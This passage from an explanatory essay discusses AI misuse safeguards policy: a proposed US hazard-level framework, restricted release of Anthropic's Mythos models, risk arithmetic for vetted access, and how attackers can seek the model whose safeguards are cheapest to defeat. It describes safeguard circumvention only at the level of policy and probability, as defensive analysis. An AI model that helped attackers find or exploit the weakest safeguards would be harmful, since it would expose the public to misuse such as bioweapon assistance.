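*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels and specify the safeguards for each, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that they complied. At least the people who profit from a release would no longer decide how dangerous it is allowed to be. But the agencies would still have to choose a tolerable failure rate, and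 they have no better data on attackers than anyone else.

### Releasing a model to fewer people

A developer that doubts its safeguards would hold up against the general public can release the model only to people it trusts. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos since April 2026, and it limits the latest version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

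Restricted release lowers the number of attempts, so it can make up for weaker safeguards. If one user in 10 million tries to misuse a model each year, a public model with 300 million users faces 30 attempts a year, and a restricted model with 10,000 users faces one every thousand years. Even if each attempt on the restricted model were 100 times as likely to succeed, the public model would still have 300 times the risk.

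The US government seems to have reasoned this way in June, when it let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but it seems to have come back first because few people could use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes those organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

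The example understates the risk of restricted release in one way, because it assumes that vetted users are no more dangerous than anyone else. Vetting should remove many people with bad intentions, but those who pass know more than most users, and the FBI's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a government scientist who would have passed most checks. Someone could also steal a vetted user's account. So the developer should still monitor vetted users in biology, even if it restricts their questions less.

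Restricted release is also unfair to everyone left out. A large bank may get the best available tool for finding its security holes while a small hospital waits. Restricting access is easier to defend as a temporary measure, in line with Toner's adaptation buffer, than as a permanent one.

### The weakest provider

A strict developer can control only its own models, and attackers can turn to others. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, found that some models' safeguards cost less than a hundredth as much to defeat as others'.

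Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and can choose between five equally capable models. On four of them, an attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and on the fifth it has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If people choose at random, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 2%. If they all find the weakest model, it is about 9.5%, and the other four developers could make their safeguards ten times stronger without changing that figure. If the fifth model's safeguards matched those of the other four, the chance would fall to 0.1%.

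Real attackers don't compare models efficiently enough to always find the one with the weakest safeguards, and that model may also know less biology. Strong safeguards on one model still stop people who try only that model, and they matter a great deal when it can do something the others can't. But once several models can give the same dangerous help, the risk to the public depends on how much safeguard failure the least careful developer accepts.

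OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. The reason for the exception is that a safeguard achieves little once attackers can easily use a less protected model. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could weaken the safeguards on everyone else's models.

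FAR.AI wants every developer to meet a minimum standard using only defences that other companies already use. This avoids the argument about acceptable risk, since a developer can hardly call a defence impractical when its competitors use it. The standard wouldn't show that the best-protected model is safe enough to release, and it couldn't bind an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. But it would make the careless developers improve first, and in the five-model example, only that helps once attackers have found the weakest model.
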